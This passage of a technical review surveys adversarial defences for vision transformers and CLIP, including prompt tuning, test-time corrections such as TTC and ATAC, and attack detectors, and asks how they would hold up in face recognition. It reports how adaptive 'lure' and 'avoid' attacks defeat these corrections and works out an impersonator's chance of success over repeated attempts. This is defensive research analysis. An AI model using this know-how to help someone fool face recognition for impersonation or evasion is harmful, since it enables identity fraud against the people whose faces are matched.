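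| Accuracy on CIFAR-10, ViT-B | Unaltered | PGD with the prompts | AutoAttack | RayS (queries) | AdaEA (transfer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, same 820,000 values | 92.64% | 3.17% | 4.2% | 11.71% | 66.27% |
| ADAPT, cross-entropy | 79.05% | 38.27% | 19.90% | 43.05% | 58.21% |
| ADAPT, KL | 68.43% | 40.21% | 18.05% | 40.09% | 52.06% |
| TRADES, all 86 million weights | 84.02% | 54.19% | 36.48% | 56.78% | 61.73% |

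ADAPT improves on the earlier prompts, but the robust accuracy of about 40% in the paper's abstract was measured with ten-step PGD. Under AutoAttack it falls by half, to little more than half the robust accuracy of full fine-tuning. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the two versions of ADAPT had robust accuracies of 13.81% and 10.96% under AutoAttack, hardly more than the 10% a model would get by always giving the same answer. Full fine-tuning did not do much better, at 16.33%.

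The RayS attack uses only the system's decisions, and its results confirm that the earlier prompts were never robust. AdaEA computes its attack on several surrogate models and transfers it to the target. Of the three prompt defences, the one trained with TRADES did best against AdaEA and worst against RayS. A developer who tested only with transferred attacks would therefore choose the TRADES prompts, which fail almost completely against an attacker who can query the system.

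This is also a problem for defences that rely on keeping the prompt secret. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) describes secret learned tokens that make vision transformers more robust to attacks computed without knowledge of the tokens, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks. It leaves open how well an attacker could infer the tokens. An attacker who can query the system may not need to infer them, because the system applies them to every query.

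ADAPT doesn't save training time either. It took 18 hours on one GPU, compared with 13 for full fine-tuning with TRADES, because every attack still has to pass through the whole network. It does save storage, since a company with a hundred tasks can keep one large network and a hundred small sets of prompts. A face recogniser normally has one task, so its operator would gain little from this.

#### Where the protection comes from

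Eskandar and colleagues also trained the parts of ADAPT separately. The figures below are for the cross-entropy version on CIFAR-10, and each row includes the final classifier.

| Trained parts | Values trained | Unaltered images | PGD with the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input prompts | 19,000 | 44.72% | 15.24% |
| Layer prompts | 230,000 | 67.45% | 26.75% |
| Input prompts and patch embedding | 600,000 | 67.80% | 29.44% |
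| Layer prompts and patch embedding | 820,000 | 79.05% | 38.27% |

With input prompts, retraining the patch embedding improved robustness slightly more than switching to layer prompts did. The patch embedding is an ordinary part of the network and accounts for roughly 70% of the values that ADAPT trains. A good part of the robustness therefore comes from conventional adversarial training of the network's first step.

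Layer prompts have more values than input prompts, which could explain their advantage. To rule this out, Eskandar and colleagues kept the total at 96 tokens and spread them over more and more layers. With all 96 in the first layer, accuracy was 27.33% on unaltered images and 18.34% under PGD with the prompts included. With 24 in each of the first four layers, the figures were 40.03% and 24.83%. Spreading them further barely helped, with eight tokens in each of the 12 layers giving 40.24% and 25.17%.

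The number of values is therefore not the whole explanation. Eskandar and colleagues conclude that the defence has to modify the feature extractor, since the frozen one is itself vulnerable. But the test does not show that the modified features are less sensitive to the attack. With all tokens in one layer, 67% of the correctly classified images survived the attack, compared with 63% when the tokens were spread over 12 layers. Spreading out the tokens improved both ordinary and robust accuracy. In the comparison of separate parts, the share that survived was higher with layer prompts (40%) than with input prompts (34%), but the layer prompts also had many more values.

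### Prompts for CLIP

In CLIP, a developer can also prompt the text encoder by replacing "a photo of a" with learned vectors. This changes the class embeddings that an image is compared with, but not the image's own embedding.

Much of this work builds on TeCoA, a method that Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022 to adversarially fine-tune CLIP's image encoder. They also tried learning visual prompts while keeping the encoder frozen. In *Stabilizing Cross-Modal Bidirectional Attribution* (2026), Feng, Wu and colleagues retested these prompts against 100-step PGD with a budget of 1/255. The prompts, trained on 16 ImageNet images per class, raised CLIP's mean accuracy across 11 datasets from 4.26% to 13.56% on attacked images but lowered it from 61.91% to 43.69% on unaltered ones.

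*One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP fine-tuned with TeCoA on the same datasets, with the same budget and number of attack steps. The fine-tuned model had 45.2% accuracy on unaltered images, about the same as visual prompts, and 32.1% robust accuracy, more than twice as high. The comparison favours fine-tuning somewhat, because the fine-tuned model used all of ImageNet and text prompts written by hand for each dataset.

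#### Text prompts on a hardened model

Li and colleagues froze the fine-tuned encoder and learned text prompts with adversarial training. Their method, APT, computes each training attack using the latest prompt. The table gives mean accuracy over the 11 datasets with 16 training images per class. Each budget has its own TeCoA model. The pixel pattern is Chen and colleagues' method.

| Addition to the TeCoA model | Unaltered, 1/255 model | PGD at 1/255 | Unaltered, 4/255 model | PGD at 4/255 |
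|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten text prompts | 45.2% | 32.1% | 33.0% | 10.3% |
| Learned pixel pattern | 45.7% | 33.6% | 32.7% | 11.3% |
| APT, one prompt for all classes | 66.5% | 49.0% | 51.1% | 20.2% |
| APT, one prompt per class | 66.6% | 49.1% | 54.2% | 20.7% |
| New final layer | 66.4% | 51.0% | 51.5% | 22.9% |

Text prompts helped far more than the pixel pattern, which added about one percentage point. But most of their gain at 1/255 came from classifying more images correctly before the attack. Of the images classified correctly at first, 71% were still classified correctly under attack with handwritten prompts, and 74% with class-specific APT. At 4/255 this share rose more, from 31% to 38%. Training a new final layer gave the highest robust accuracy at both budgets.

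The attack was adaptive in that it used the same text prompt as the deployed model. Li and colleagues had first checked how much this matters by attacking a TeCoA model with six different prompts. The matching prompt almost always gave the strongest attack, and using a different one could make robust accuracy look about three percentage points too high. They also found that none of APT, the pixel pattern or a new final layer effectively protected a CLIP model that had not been robustly pre-trained.

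#### Repairing the features of an ordinary model

In *NAP-Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to protect ordinary CLIP. Their earlier method, AdvPT, learned only text prompts, and they assumed the attacker had only the image encoder. In the new tests, they gave the attacker both encoders and the learned text prompt.

NAP-Tuning trains prompts in all 12 layers of both encoders. It also adds a TokenRefiner to each layer, a small two-layer network meant to undo the damage an attack has done to each token. For a damaged feature z, it estimates a correction R(z) and passes on z + R(z). Zhang and colleagues trained everything on 16 images per class, with five-step PGD at 1/255. The table shows mean results over 11 datasets with a ViT-B image encoder, also at 1/255. FAP is an earlier method that learns prompts in both encoders.

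| Method | Unaltered images | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.3% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| AdvPT, text prompts | 73.9% | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| AdvPT-V, visual prompts | 54.4% | 21.0% | 16.4% |
| FAP, text and visual prompts | 68.5% | 37.8% | 16.1% |
| NAP-Tuning | 73.5% | 49.9% | 48.9% |

Once the attacker knew the text prompt, AdvPT offered no protection. An attack moved the image features by 8.67 units without AdvPT and 8.63 with it, while NAP-Tuning reduced the shift to 1.96. FAP lost more than half its robust accuracy when AutoAttack replaced PGD. This casts doubt on Feng and colleagues' method, which only slightly outperformed FAP in a test that used only PGD.

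NAP-Tuning lost only one point under AutoAttack, which is encouraging. However, most of its advantage comes from the refiners, which are additional networks, not prompts, and Zhang and colleagues do not report an attack designed specifically against them. The protection also weakens quickly as the perturbation budget grows. In a test apparently on pictures of flowers, the model trained at 1/255 was 86.5% accurate at that budget, 17.1% at 4/255 and 0.1% at 8/255.

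Zhang and colleagues also compare NAP-Tuning with TeCoA, using a version of CLIP with larger patches. NAP-Tuning had 69.1% accuracy on unaltered images and 44.9% under PGD, while TeCoA had 36.8% and 21.5%. They conclude that fine-tuning the encoder damages what CLIP has learned. But Li and colleagues measured 45.2% and 32.1% for TeCoA, and 66.6% and 49.1% after adding APT, a learned text prompt. On these figures, TeCoA with APT is slightly more robust than NAP-Tuning, although the two teams trained their models differently. NAP-Tuning is also not much faster than fine-tuning. It took 99 minutes on one dataset, and TeCoA took 123.

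*Discrete Latent Features Ablate Adversarial Attack* (ICLR 2026) describes DEFEAT, a related method that combines adversarially trained prompts with a module that reconstructs the image features from discrete values, so that small shifts tend to disappear. It compared well with other adversarial prompt tuning methods on 15 datasets. If the module chooses the nearest value from a fixed list, much like the rounding in SABRE, a convincing test would need BPDA or a similar technique.

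### From classifiers to faces

Learned prompts are added to an existing model, and general models such as CLIP are poor at recognising faces before adaptation. Chettaoui, Damer and Boutros (2024), in *FRoundation*, tested CLIP and DINOv2, another general image model, without further training. The largest CLIP models scored about 96% on LFW, but on IJB-C, a harder set of faces, CLIP ViT-L accepted only 25.23% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in 100,000. A much smaller transformer trained on faces accepted 88.30%. The smallest DINOv2 accepted 2.87%, probably because its developers had blurred the faces in its training pictures.

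Chettaoui and colleagues adapted the models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a trained weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

With rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 weights needs 32,768 new values instead of about a million. After training, the developer adds BA to W₀, and the model runs as fast as before. Training this way on photographs of only 1,000 people raised the smallest DINOv2's mean accuracy on five test sets from 64.70% to 87.10%. The same type of network trained from scratch on those photographs reached 69.96%.

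Chettaoui, Ozgur and colleagues (2026), in *IJCB-AFMFR 2026*, report on a competition to adapt CLIP ViT-L with about three million synthetic faces.

| Trained part of CLIP | Mean accuracy on five sets | Genuine pairs accepted on IJB-C at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.44% | 25.23% |
| Final projection | 91.37% | 55.83% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 93.62% | 76.71% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 94.64% | 82.46% |
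| All weights | 95.51% | 87.42% |

Accuracy at the strict threshold clearly rises with the amount of the network the teams could change, although their training settings also differed. With only 250,000 training images, the order reversed, and LoRA with rank 1,024 reached 81.13% while training all the weights reached 60.49%. None of the entries used prompt tokens, so the competition did not test them. The poor result for the final projection suggests a small addition may not be enough to separate similar faces.

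The competition ranked entries by recognition accuracy and measured demographic bias, but did not test resistance to attacks. No published study appears to have tested attacks on a general model adapted to face recognition in this way. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) adapts CLIP with prompts to detect attacked faces rather than identify people.

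The classifier results can still help to predict what would happen. A text prompt has no direct counterpart in face matching, because the adapted recognisers compare one image with another and do not use the text encoder. The developer would have to put prompts in the image encoder, process both photographs with them, and train against attacks on

cos(f(θ, x + δ), f(θ, r))

The prompts would also have to protect people who were not in the training data. When Li and colleagues learned a text prompt on ImageNet and tested it on ten other datasets at 4/255, mean robust accuracy rose only from 10.4% to 12.1%. At 1/255, Feng and colleagues' prompts had 38.22% robust accuracy on classes from their training data and 25.44% on new ones.

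That budget is also very small for faces. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the median change needed to dodge an undefended recogniser was between 1.06 and 1.78 colour levels. An attacker limited to one level would therefore fail on more than half of the pairs even without a defence. A useful prompt would have to work at 4/255 or more. When NAP-Tuning was trained at 4/255 in the flower test, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 96.1% to 87.5%, and the model still misclassified 44% of the images attacked at 4/255.

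## Can a defence compute a new correction for each image?

A universal prompt has to suit every image, while the attacker fits each perturbation to one image. A defender can remove this disadvantage by computing a new correction for each image. Since 2025, researchers have proposed many such defences for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and tested them on image classification.

### What the defender gains and what it costs

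If c(x) is the correction computed for image x, the defended system is

g(x) = f(x + c(x))

Suppose the attacker has added a perturbation δ to a clean photograph. A universal prompt has to counter every possible δ with the same pattern, but a correction computed for this image could in principle be −δ, which would restore the photograph exactly. The correction has as many adjustable values as the perturbation, so capacity no longer limits the defence.

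The difficulty is finding −δ. The developer of a universal prompt trains it on labelled images, but a system that has just received a photograph has neither the correct label nor the clean version. It has to optimise a substitute objective that it can compute from the image alone, such as prediction confidence, so the correction helps only to the extent that improving this objective also improves recognition.

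Computing a correction for each image takes time, especially if it needs gradients. The attacker can also influence the correction, because c(x) depends on an image they control, whereas a universal prompt is fixed. They can look for a δ that makes the correction fail or push in the wrong direction. If the gradient of c(x) is hard to compute, the attacker can use BPDA to replace it with a simpler one.

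### Counterattacking the image

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, introduced test-time counterattacks (TTC). They had noticed that faint random noise moves CLIP's embedding of an attacked image less than its embedding of a clean one. They call this "false stability" and suggest that the attack has trapped the image in a bad region of the embedding space. TTC uses PGD to push it out:

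1. Add random noise n of up to 4/255 to the image x.
2. Measure how far the embedding moves relative to its length, τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.
3. If τ is 0.2 or more, treat the image as clean and classify it with the noise still on it.
4. Otherwise, start from the noise and take two PGD steps that increase the distance from f(x), keeping every change within 4/255.
5. Average the starting noise and the results of the two steps, with about 87% of the weight on the last one.
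6. Add this average to the image and classify it.

Step 4 only moves the embedding away from its current position. Su and Balogh (2025) object in *ATAC* that nothing in this goal directs the embedding back to the image's original meaning.

Xing and colleagues tested TTC on 16 datasets against ten-step PGD attacks. At an attack strength of 1/255, TTC raised CLIP's mean robust accuracy from 2.70% to 39.17%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 61.51% to 59.75%. At 4/255, they used five counterattack steps, and robust accuracy rose from 0.09% to 20.63%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell to 55.99%. Random noise alone gave almost no protection, so the counterattack needs its PGD steps. But the best number of these steps depends on the strength of the attack, which an operator does not know.

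An attack can do better than this without taking TTC into account. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, attacked plain CLIP at 4/255 with 100 PGD steps instead of ten. On the ten datasets in both sets of tests, TTC's mean robust accuracy was 6.6%, compared with 16.3% in the original tests. Part of the difference may come from TTC's settings, because Kim and Um used the defaults. They also found that τ is an unreliable sign of an attack. On a set of sketches, it rose as the attack's budget grew from 1/255 to 4/255 and then fell at 8/255.

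In all these tests, the attacker knew CLIP's weights but did not know that the system would counterattack. Xing and colleagues describe an attack that includes one counterattack step in its gradient, but report no results for it.

### Tuning a prompt or a border for one image

Test-time prompt tuning leaves the image alone and adjusts the text prompt. The system first makes many altered views of the image, for example by cropping it at random, and computes the class probabilities for each. It then measures the entropy of each prediction:

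H(p) = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_C log p_C)

Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability. The system keeps the views with the lowest entropy and changes the prompt by gradient descent to lower their entropy further (Hai, Wang and Wei, 2026, *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness*).

R-TPT, a 2025 version designed to withstand attacks, normally uses 64 views and one gradient step. It lowers the entropy of each selected view separately, then averages the predictions, giving more weight to views whose embeddings closely resemble those of other views. Low entropy means only that the model is confident, so if most of the views still carry the attack, tuning can make the model more confident in the wrong answer. Su and Balogh add that misclassified views may also closely resemble each other.

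Test-time padding (TTP), a 2026 method, is closer to a visual prompt. It surrounds the image with a learned border, much like the frames that Bahng and colleagues learned, but it learns new border values for each image by backpropagating through the image encoder.

Jang, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *T-VSS*, compared R-TPT and TTP on eight datasets, using CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. The attack was 100-step PGD at 4/255, computed on plain CLIP. Mean robust accuracy was 39.9% with R-TPT and 42.9% with TTP. Averaging the predictions for 64 altered views of each image, without any tuning, gave 31.8%. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from the altered views, which disrupt a perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions, as a different face detector does.

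### Correcting the embedding directly

ATAC, which Su and Balogh released in November 2025, does not change the image or the prompt. It makes five views of the image, one mirrored and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. The drift is the difference between a view's embedding and that of the image itself:

dᵢ = f(xᵢ) − f(x)

The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which would push the embedding further from the views, but the paper's explanation only makes sense with the sign used here.

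Rotating a clean photograph moves the embedding in scattered directions. Rotating an attacked one weakens the attack, so all five drifts tend to point the same way, back towards the original meaning. ATAC measures their agreement as the average cosine similarity between each drift and the mean drift d̄. If this exceeds 0.85, it replaces the embedding with

f(x) + 7 · d̄

and otherwise leaves the embedding unchanged. It needs no gradients.

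With a ViT-B/32 image encoder, ATAC had a mean robust accuracy of 80.94% across 13 datasets under ten-step PGD at 4/255. Its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 60.20%, which is slightly below plain CLIP's 62.57%.

#### Why attacked images were easier than clean ones

A defence that works better on attacked images than on clean ones must be getting information from the attack. Su and Balogh attribute this information to the true label. An ordinary PGD attack on a classifier uses the label to lower the score of the correct class, so the perturbation pushes the embedding away from that class. ATAC estimates the direction of this push and reverses it.

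The factor of 7 makes the correction overshoot. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.30 to the caption "a photo of a dog", and the attack lowers this to 0.10. The rotated views score 0.15 on average. The correction then raises the score to 0.10 + 7 × 0.05 = 0.45, well above the clean photograph's 0.30. ATAC rescales the embedding afterwards, but this affects all captions equally, so their order does not change.

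Su and Balogh tested the explanation on six datasets by varying how much the attack reveals about the label.

| Attack on plain CLIP | Mean robust accuracy with ATAC |
|---|---|
| PGD at 127.5/255 | 88.74% |
| PGD at 4/255 | 81.36% |
| PGD at 4/255, stopped at the first error | 54.13% |
| PGD that moves the embedding without using the label | 37.51% |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 35.44% |

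An attack with a budget of 127.5/255 can turn every photograph grey, as in the tests of SABRE, so the 88.74% shows that the attack failed to use its budget. Su and Balogh ran this test to check their explanation, not to claim robustness at that budget.

The last row is the closest to impersonation. Another 2026 method, DBD, also uses the direction of the attack. Jang and colleagues found that, at 4/255, DBD correctly classified 98.8% of attacked images from Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, but only 90.4% of unaltered ones.

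### When the attacker knows about the correction

Su and Balogh also designed two adaptive attacks on ATAC. In both, the attacker knows the views, the threshold and the size of the correction, and replaces the abrupt threshold with a steep but smooth curve to get a usable gradient.

The "lure" attack tries to trigger the correction and make it produce a wrong answer. If A is the agreement between the drifts and L the classification loss, it maximises

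L(corrected embedding) + A

The "avoid" attack tries to fool plain CLIP without triggering the correction, so it maximises

L(uncorrected embedding) − A

Su and Balogh attacked TTC with two corresponding strategies. The table gives mean robust accuracy on six datasets at 4/255.

| Attack | TTC | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on plain CLIP | 16.46% | 76.67% |
| Avoid | 2.78% | 24.25% |
| Lure | 1.28% | 7.21% |

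The avoid attack is weaker because its two aims conflict. Raising the loss pushes the embedding steadily away from the correct class, which makes the drifts agree. Su and Balogh suggest that the lure attack succeeds by finding perturbations that rotation and mirroring weaken less.

These figures are upper limits on robustness because the adaptive attacks used only ten steps. The sample was also small. Every percentage for a single dataset is a multiple of 1/240, which suggests that Su and Balogh attacked about 240 images per dataset.

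AutoAttack did not reveal the weakness. At a budget of 4/255, ATAC's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 57.49% under AutoAttack and 5.83% under the lure attack, and on DTD, a texture dataset, it was 40.00% and 3.33%.

### The methods of 2026

Two newer methods build on the same ideas. One, Kim and Um's multi-view counterattack (MAC), makes a second, slightly altered view of the image and counterattacks both views. It applies the counterattack more strongly to views whose embeddings change a lot when it alters them again, then averages the predictions.

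Jang and colleagues' T-VSS makes 64 views of the incoming image and subtracts the image's embedding from those of the other views. It then finds the few directions that account for 90% of the variation in these differences. For images attacked on ViT-B/16, about two directions are normally enough. One gradient step sets how far to move along each direction to lower the entropy of the predictions. T-VSS encodes the views only once, so it doesn't need gradients through the image encoder.

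The table compares ordinary and adaptive attacks at 4/255. The first three methods' results are for flowers and textures, in that order, with ViT-B/16. MAC's results are averages over ten datasets with ViT-B/32.

| Defence | What it computes for each image | Attack on plain CLIP | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-TPT | a text prompt | 44.6%, 32.8% | 0.0%, 2.1% |
| TTP | a border of pixels | 47.2%, 36.0% | 0.9%, 1.3% |
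| T-VSS | a shift of the embedding | 50.6%, 37.4% | 4.0%, 7.2% |
| MAC | a pixel perturbation for each view | 45.2% | 17.5% |

Jang and colleagues do not restate the budget for their adaptive test, but it was apparently the same as in the ordinary test. On a ResNet-50 image encoder, where the ordinary budget was only 1/255, T-VSS kept 40.1% accuracy on flowers and 26.7% on textures against the adaptive attack, compared with 1.5% and 4.4% for TTP.

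Stronger attacks could lower these figures. Jang and colleagues estimated each gradient from a single random draw of the views, and averaging over more draws might have strengthened the attack. The attack on MAC used the simplest form of BPDA, which does not account for how the counterattack changes with the image. This may have weakened the attack, as it did with SABRE.

MAC also loses much of its advantage against an attack that uses no knowledge of the defence. An attack with input diversity, which resizes the image at random, reduced MAC's robust accuracy to 21.3%. Most of MAC's protection depends on a small rotation, shift and rescaling of the image. When Kim and Um left these out, accuracy under ordinary PGD fell from 45.2% to 6.0%.

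*TAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends prompt tuning by replacing the single prompt with a bank of prompts and a small network that mixes them for each image. Tuning also moves the statistics of the image tokens towards reference values computed beforehand from ImageNet. On 11 datasets, mean accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.1% with ViT-B/32 and 54.1% with ViT-B/16. The abstract does not give the attack budget, and ATAC's results show how far AutoAttack can overstate the robustness of this kind of defence.

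Random cropping and distortion can destroy the small details that distinguish similar classes, a problem that also matters for faces. Hai and colleagues' A-TPT addresses this by using the model's attention to find the informative regions, altering them less than the background, and giving less weight to views in which the attention is fragmented.

#### Comparison with adversarial training

Jang and colleagues report that T-VSS is also more robust than CLIP models with adversarial fine-tuning. With ViT-B/32 at 4/255, it had 41.0% robust accuracy on eight datasets, compared with 40.2% for FARE, the best of the fine-tuned models, and 32.2% for TeCoA. But in another test in the paper, with the same datasets and budget, TeCoA had only 12.3%. The likely reason is that the first comparison used perturbations computed on ordinary CLIP, so it tested the fine-tuned models only against a transferred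 attack.

When attacked directly, TeCoA kept 9.0% accuracy on flowers and 10.7% on textures. T-VSS scored lower on both against an attacker who knew the defence, although the two models used different image encoders. Neither would be much use under attack, and TeCoA classified only about half as many unaltered images correctly as T-VSS did.

### How long the correction takes

Su and Balogh timed three of the defences on 1,000 images with one graphics processor.

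| Defence | Time per image | Compared with plain CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 ms | 1× |
| ATAC | 18.4 ms | 5× |
| TTC | 20.7 ms | 6× |
| R-TPT | 916 ms | 252× |

Prompt tuning is slow partly because it handles one image at a time, while TTC and ATAC can process many together. On different hardware, Kim and Um found that MAC took a little over twice as long as plain CLIP, and R-TPT more than 100 times as long.

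Using fewer views also makes T-VSS faster, while lowering robust accuracy slightly. With ResNet-50 on a set of human-action images, reducing the number of views from 64 to eight cut the time per image from 0.383 to 0.046 seconds and lowered robust accuracy at 1/255 from 52.5% to 49.0%.

Most of these delays would probably be acceptable in a face recognition system. The system would have to correct only the incoming photograph, not the stored ones, so the delay would not grow with the size of the gallery.

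### Would these corrections work on faces?

TTC would be the easiest to transfer to face recognition, because it needs only an image encoder. But a face recogniser accepts a match only if the similarity exceeds a fixed threshold, whereas a classifier only has to choose the right caption from a list. A counterattack that moves a genuine photograph's embedding could therefore cause a false non-match even if no other person's photograph is more similar.

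ATAC's rotations might also be a problem for faces. Recognition software straightens a face before computing its embedding, so the network rarely processes one tilted by 30 degrees. Tilting any face might then move the embedding in a consistent direction, which ATAC would mistake for an attack. The developer would need to find other alterations that weaken attacks but hardly affect clean faces.

The methods that lower entropy need a list of possible answers, which verification lacks because it compares one face with one passport photograph. In identification, the enrolled people could serve as the list, but making the prediction more confident would favour one of them even when the person at the camera is not enrolled. The correction could then increase false matches.

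### Is partial robustness worth having?

Su and Balogh argue that ATAC remains useful in the worst case because it keeps some accuracy and makes attacks take more computation. Their adaptive attacks took about 0.65 seconds per image against ATAC and 0.15 seconds or less against TTC. The extra time would hardly deter someone trying to get into a bank account, who could compute 1,000 altered photographs in about 11 minutes.

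The lure attack also left ATAC with too little accuracy to be of much use. On the six datasets, ATAC classified about 57% of unaltered images correctly and 7.21% of those altered by the attack, so the attack overturned roughly 87% of the correct answers.

An impersonator needs only one success. If the defence blocks each attempt with probability r, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

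1 − rⁿ

| Share of attempts blocked | One attempt | Three attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (ATAC, lure attack) | 87% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 95% | 5% | 14% | 40% |

Real attempts are not fully independent, since a photograph that fails once may well fail again. But the attacker can change the photograph, the starting point of the attack or the victim, and a random defence gives a new result each time. A limit of three attempts would help, unless the attacker has a copy of the system and can test the photographs on it first. The first row also overstates the danger, because the lure attack succeeds with any wrong class, while an impersonator has to match a particular person.

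Partial robustness is more useful when the attacker has to succeed every time, as when someone wants to stay unrecognised in ten separate images. If each attempt works 87% of the time and the attempts are independent, all ten work about 25% of the time. If the defence cuts the success rate of each attempt to 50%, that chance falls to about 0.1%. Someone who submits a single altered photograph to enrol under a second name doesn't face this disadvantage, because they only have to succeed once.

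## Can a prompted model detect attacked or synthetic faces?

A detector only has to flag an attacked image so that the system can reject it before matching, whereas a prompt or correction that protects a classifier has to recover the right answer from the image. Developers can use prompts to turn a pretrained model such as CLIP into a detector without changing the face recogniser. Kilany and Mahfouz describe the usual design as a binary classifier trained to distinguish real images from adversarial ones.

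Let d(x) be the detector's suspicion score for an image x, and κ the score that triggers an alarm. The system accepts a claimed identity only if

d(x) < κ and s(x, r) ≥ τ

where s(x, r) is the similarity to the reference photograph r and τ is the match threshold. An impersonator has to meet both conditions. Against dodging, a detector is less useful, because rejecting an image does not reveal who is in it. If a street camera flags a painted face, the operator still does not know whose face it is.

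Prompts are better suited to detecting attacked or synthetic faces than to matching faces. Detection has the same two classes, genuine and suspect, however many people enrol, so nobody needs their own prompt. The stored embeddings also stay valid, and a genuine photograph that passes the detector gets the same similarity score as before. But the operator has to run a second network, which will wrongly reject some honest users.

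### Generated faces

Gupta, Raja and Passerone's pilot study, *Visual Prompt Engineering for Enhancing Facial Recognition Systems Robustness Against Evasion Attacks* (2024), combines an attack and a defence. The attack uses a GAN to generate faces that a recogniser accepts as a real user. The "best-match" faces look much like the user, while the "average-match" faces are only partially constructed images of the user. The recogniser accepted both kinds, so a fake can pass without looking convincing to a person.

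As a defence, Gupta and colleagues extended visual prompt engineering, which adapts a model with prompts, to detect synthetic images. They tested the detector on faces they had generated and on part of TrueFace, a public dataset.

| Test images | Detection accuracy | Errors per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Average match | 97.92% | 21 |
| Best match | 87.08% | 129 |
| TrueFace, after sharing on social networks | 91.96% | 80 |

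The detector makes about six times as many errors in the best-match case as in the average-match case. This is a serious weakness, because an impersonator can generate many pictures and submit only the best ones. If each best-match picture had a 12.92% chance of passing the detector and the attempts were independent, at least one of five pictures would pass about half the time.

The TrueFace result is useful because the pictures did not come from the team's own generator. According to *TrueFake* (2025), which introduces a newer dataset, TrueFace has 70,000 real faces and 80,000 fakes made with StyleGAN models. Social networks compress shared pictures, which damages the traces that detectors rely on. Platforms also change their image processing often, so developers have to keep retraining their detectors. But StyleGAN is an older face generator, and 91.96% accuracy on its pictures is weak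 evidence of how well the model would detect faces from a diffusion model.

The abstract describes an attack on the recogniser, not the detector, so the three figures are evidence about an attacker who does not try to evade the detector.

They also don't cover most other attacks on face recognition. If Anna adds faint noise to her photograph, the picture still came from a camera, as did a picture of somebody wearing printed glasses or face paint. These pictures don't contain the traces of a face generator, so a detector of synthetic faces may classify them as genuine.

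### Faint noise

The detector in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* detects noise instead. It uses a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, to choose between two phrases, each made of learned vectors followed by the word "Clean" or "Adversarial".

The researchers also trained an adapter, a small two-layer network A that adjusts the embedding f of the picture:

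f* = α · A(f) + (1 − α) · f

where α sets how much the adapter contributes. CLIP itself stays fixed.

The detector's training set had 1,999 clean celebrity faces and 8,000 attacked ones, 1,000 from each of eight attacks. Seven of the attacks were FGSM, PGD and closely related methods. The eighth was TIPIM, the pixel-noise attack written as TIP-IM in comparisons of image quality. The test set had 106,344 images.

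| Trained parts | Values trained | Accuracy on the other seven attacks | Accuracy on TIPIM | Clean faces flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | 12,000 | 99.5% | 99.44% | 7% |
| Adapter | 590,000 | 99.8% | 99.77% | 2–3% |
| Both | 590,000 | 99.87% | 99.80% | 2% |

The prompt does well for its size, but the adapter alone is better, and adding the prompt to it raises accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points.

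The estimates in the last column come from a second measure, macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. An error in the smaller class lowers it more than an error in the larger one. If all the tests used the same mix of images, the accuracy and macro-F1 scores imply that only about 7% of the test images were clean. A program that called every image attacked would then reach about 93% accuracy. With so few clean images, a detector can be 99.4% accurate and still flag about one clean face in 14 as attacked.

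#### Attacks that the detector has not met

The researchers also trained the detector on one attack at a time and tested it on the others. After training on FGSM alone, it reached at least 98.39% accuracy on six other attacks but only 94.47% on TIPIM. Because the test included so few clean images, the TIPIM result means that the detector missed about 6% of the attacked images.

The paper attributes the drop to TIPIM's physical perturbations, but TIPIM is a digital attack. A more likely reason is that its noise has a different texture. A detector trained on TIM, an attack that smooths its gradient over neighbouring pixels, reached 99.09% accuracy on TIPIM. The detector may therefore have learned to recognise the noise of one family of attacks, which would not help it detect a new family.

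Stronger noise was also easier to detect. The study used budgets of 5/255 and 10/255, and the 94.47% apparently comes from the weaker one. In the other test, the same detector reached 99.67% on TIPIM. An attacker who knows an undefended recogniser typically needs to change each pixel by less than two of the 255 levels, so the study didn't test the faintest attacks, which are probably the hardest to detect.

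It also does not name the model that the attacks were meant to fool or report how often they succeeded, so some of the detected images may have been harmless. An operator needs to know how many of the images that would fool the matcher also pass the detector, which accuracy over all attacked images does not measure.

### Physical and digital attacks together

A bank's app may receive physical attacks, such as a printed photograph held up to the camera, and digital ones, such as a face swap sent through a virtual camera. Several groups have adapted pretrained models to detect both. They often use UniAttackData, which has 28,706 images of 1,800 people. Each person appears in one genuine image and in several physical and digital attacks, including adversarial ones, so a detector cannot do well by associating particular people with attacks.

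*DINO-VPT* (Gallin-Martel, Feng and colleagues, 2026) arranges prompt tokens in a tree. The first level has one token each for live faces, digital attacks and physical attacks. The second level divides digital attacks into forgeries and adversarial images, and physical attacks into prints and replayed videos. A small routing network uses the image patches to select one token from each level. The first-level token enters the transformer at the start, and the second-level token some layers later.

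Gallin-Martel and colleagues retrain all of the underlying model, DINOv2, along with the prompts, so their method is ordinary fine-tuning with prompts added. It requires more compute than training only the prompts on a fixed network.

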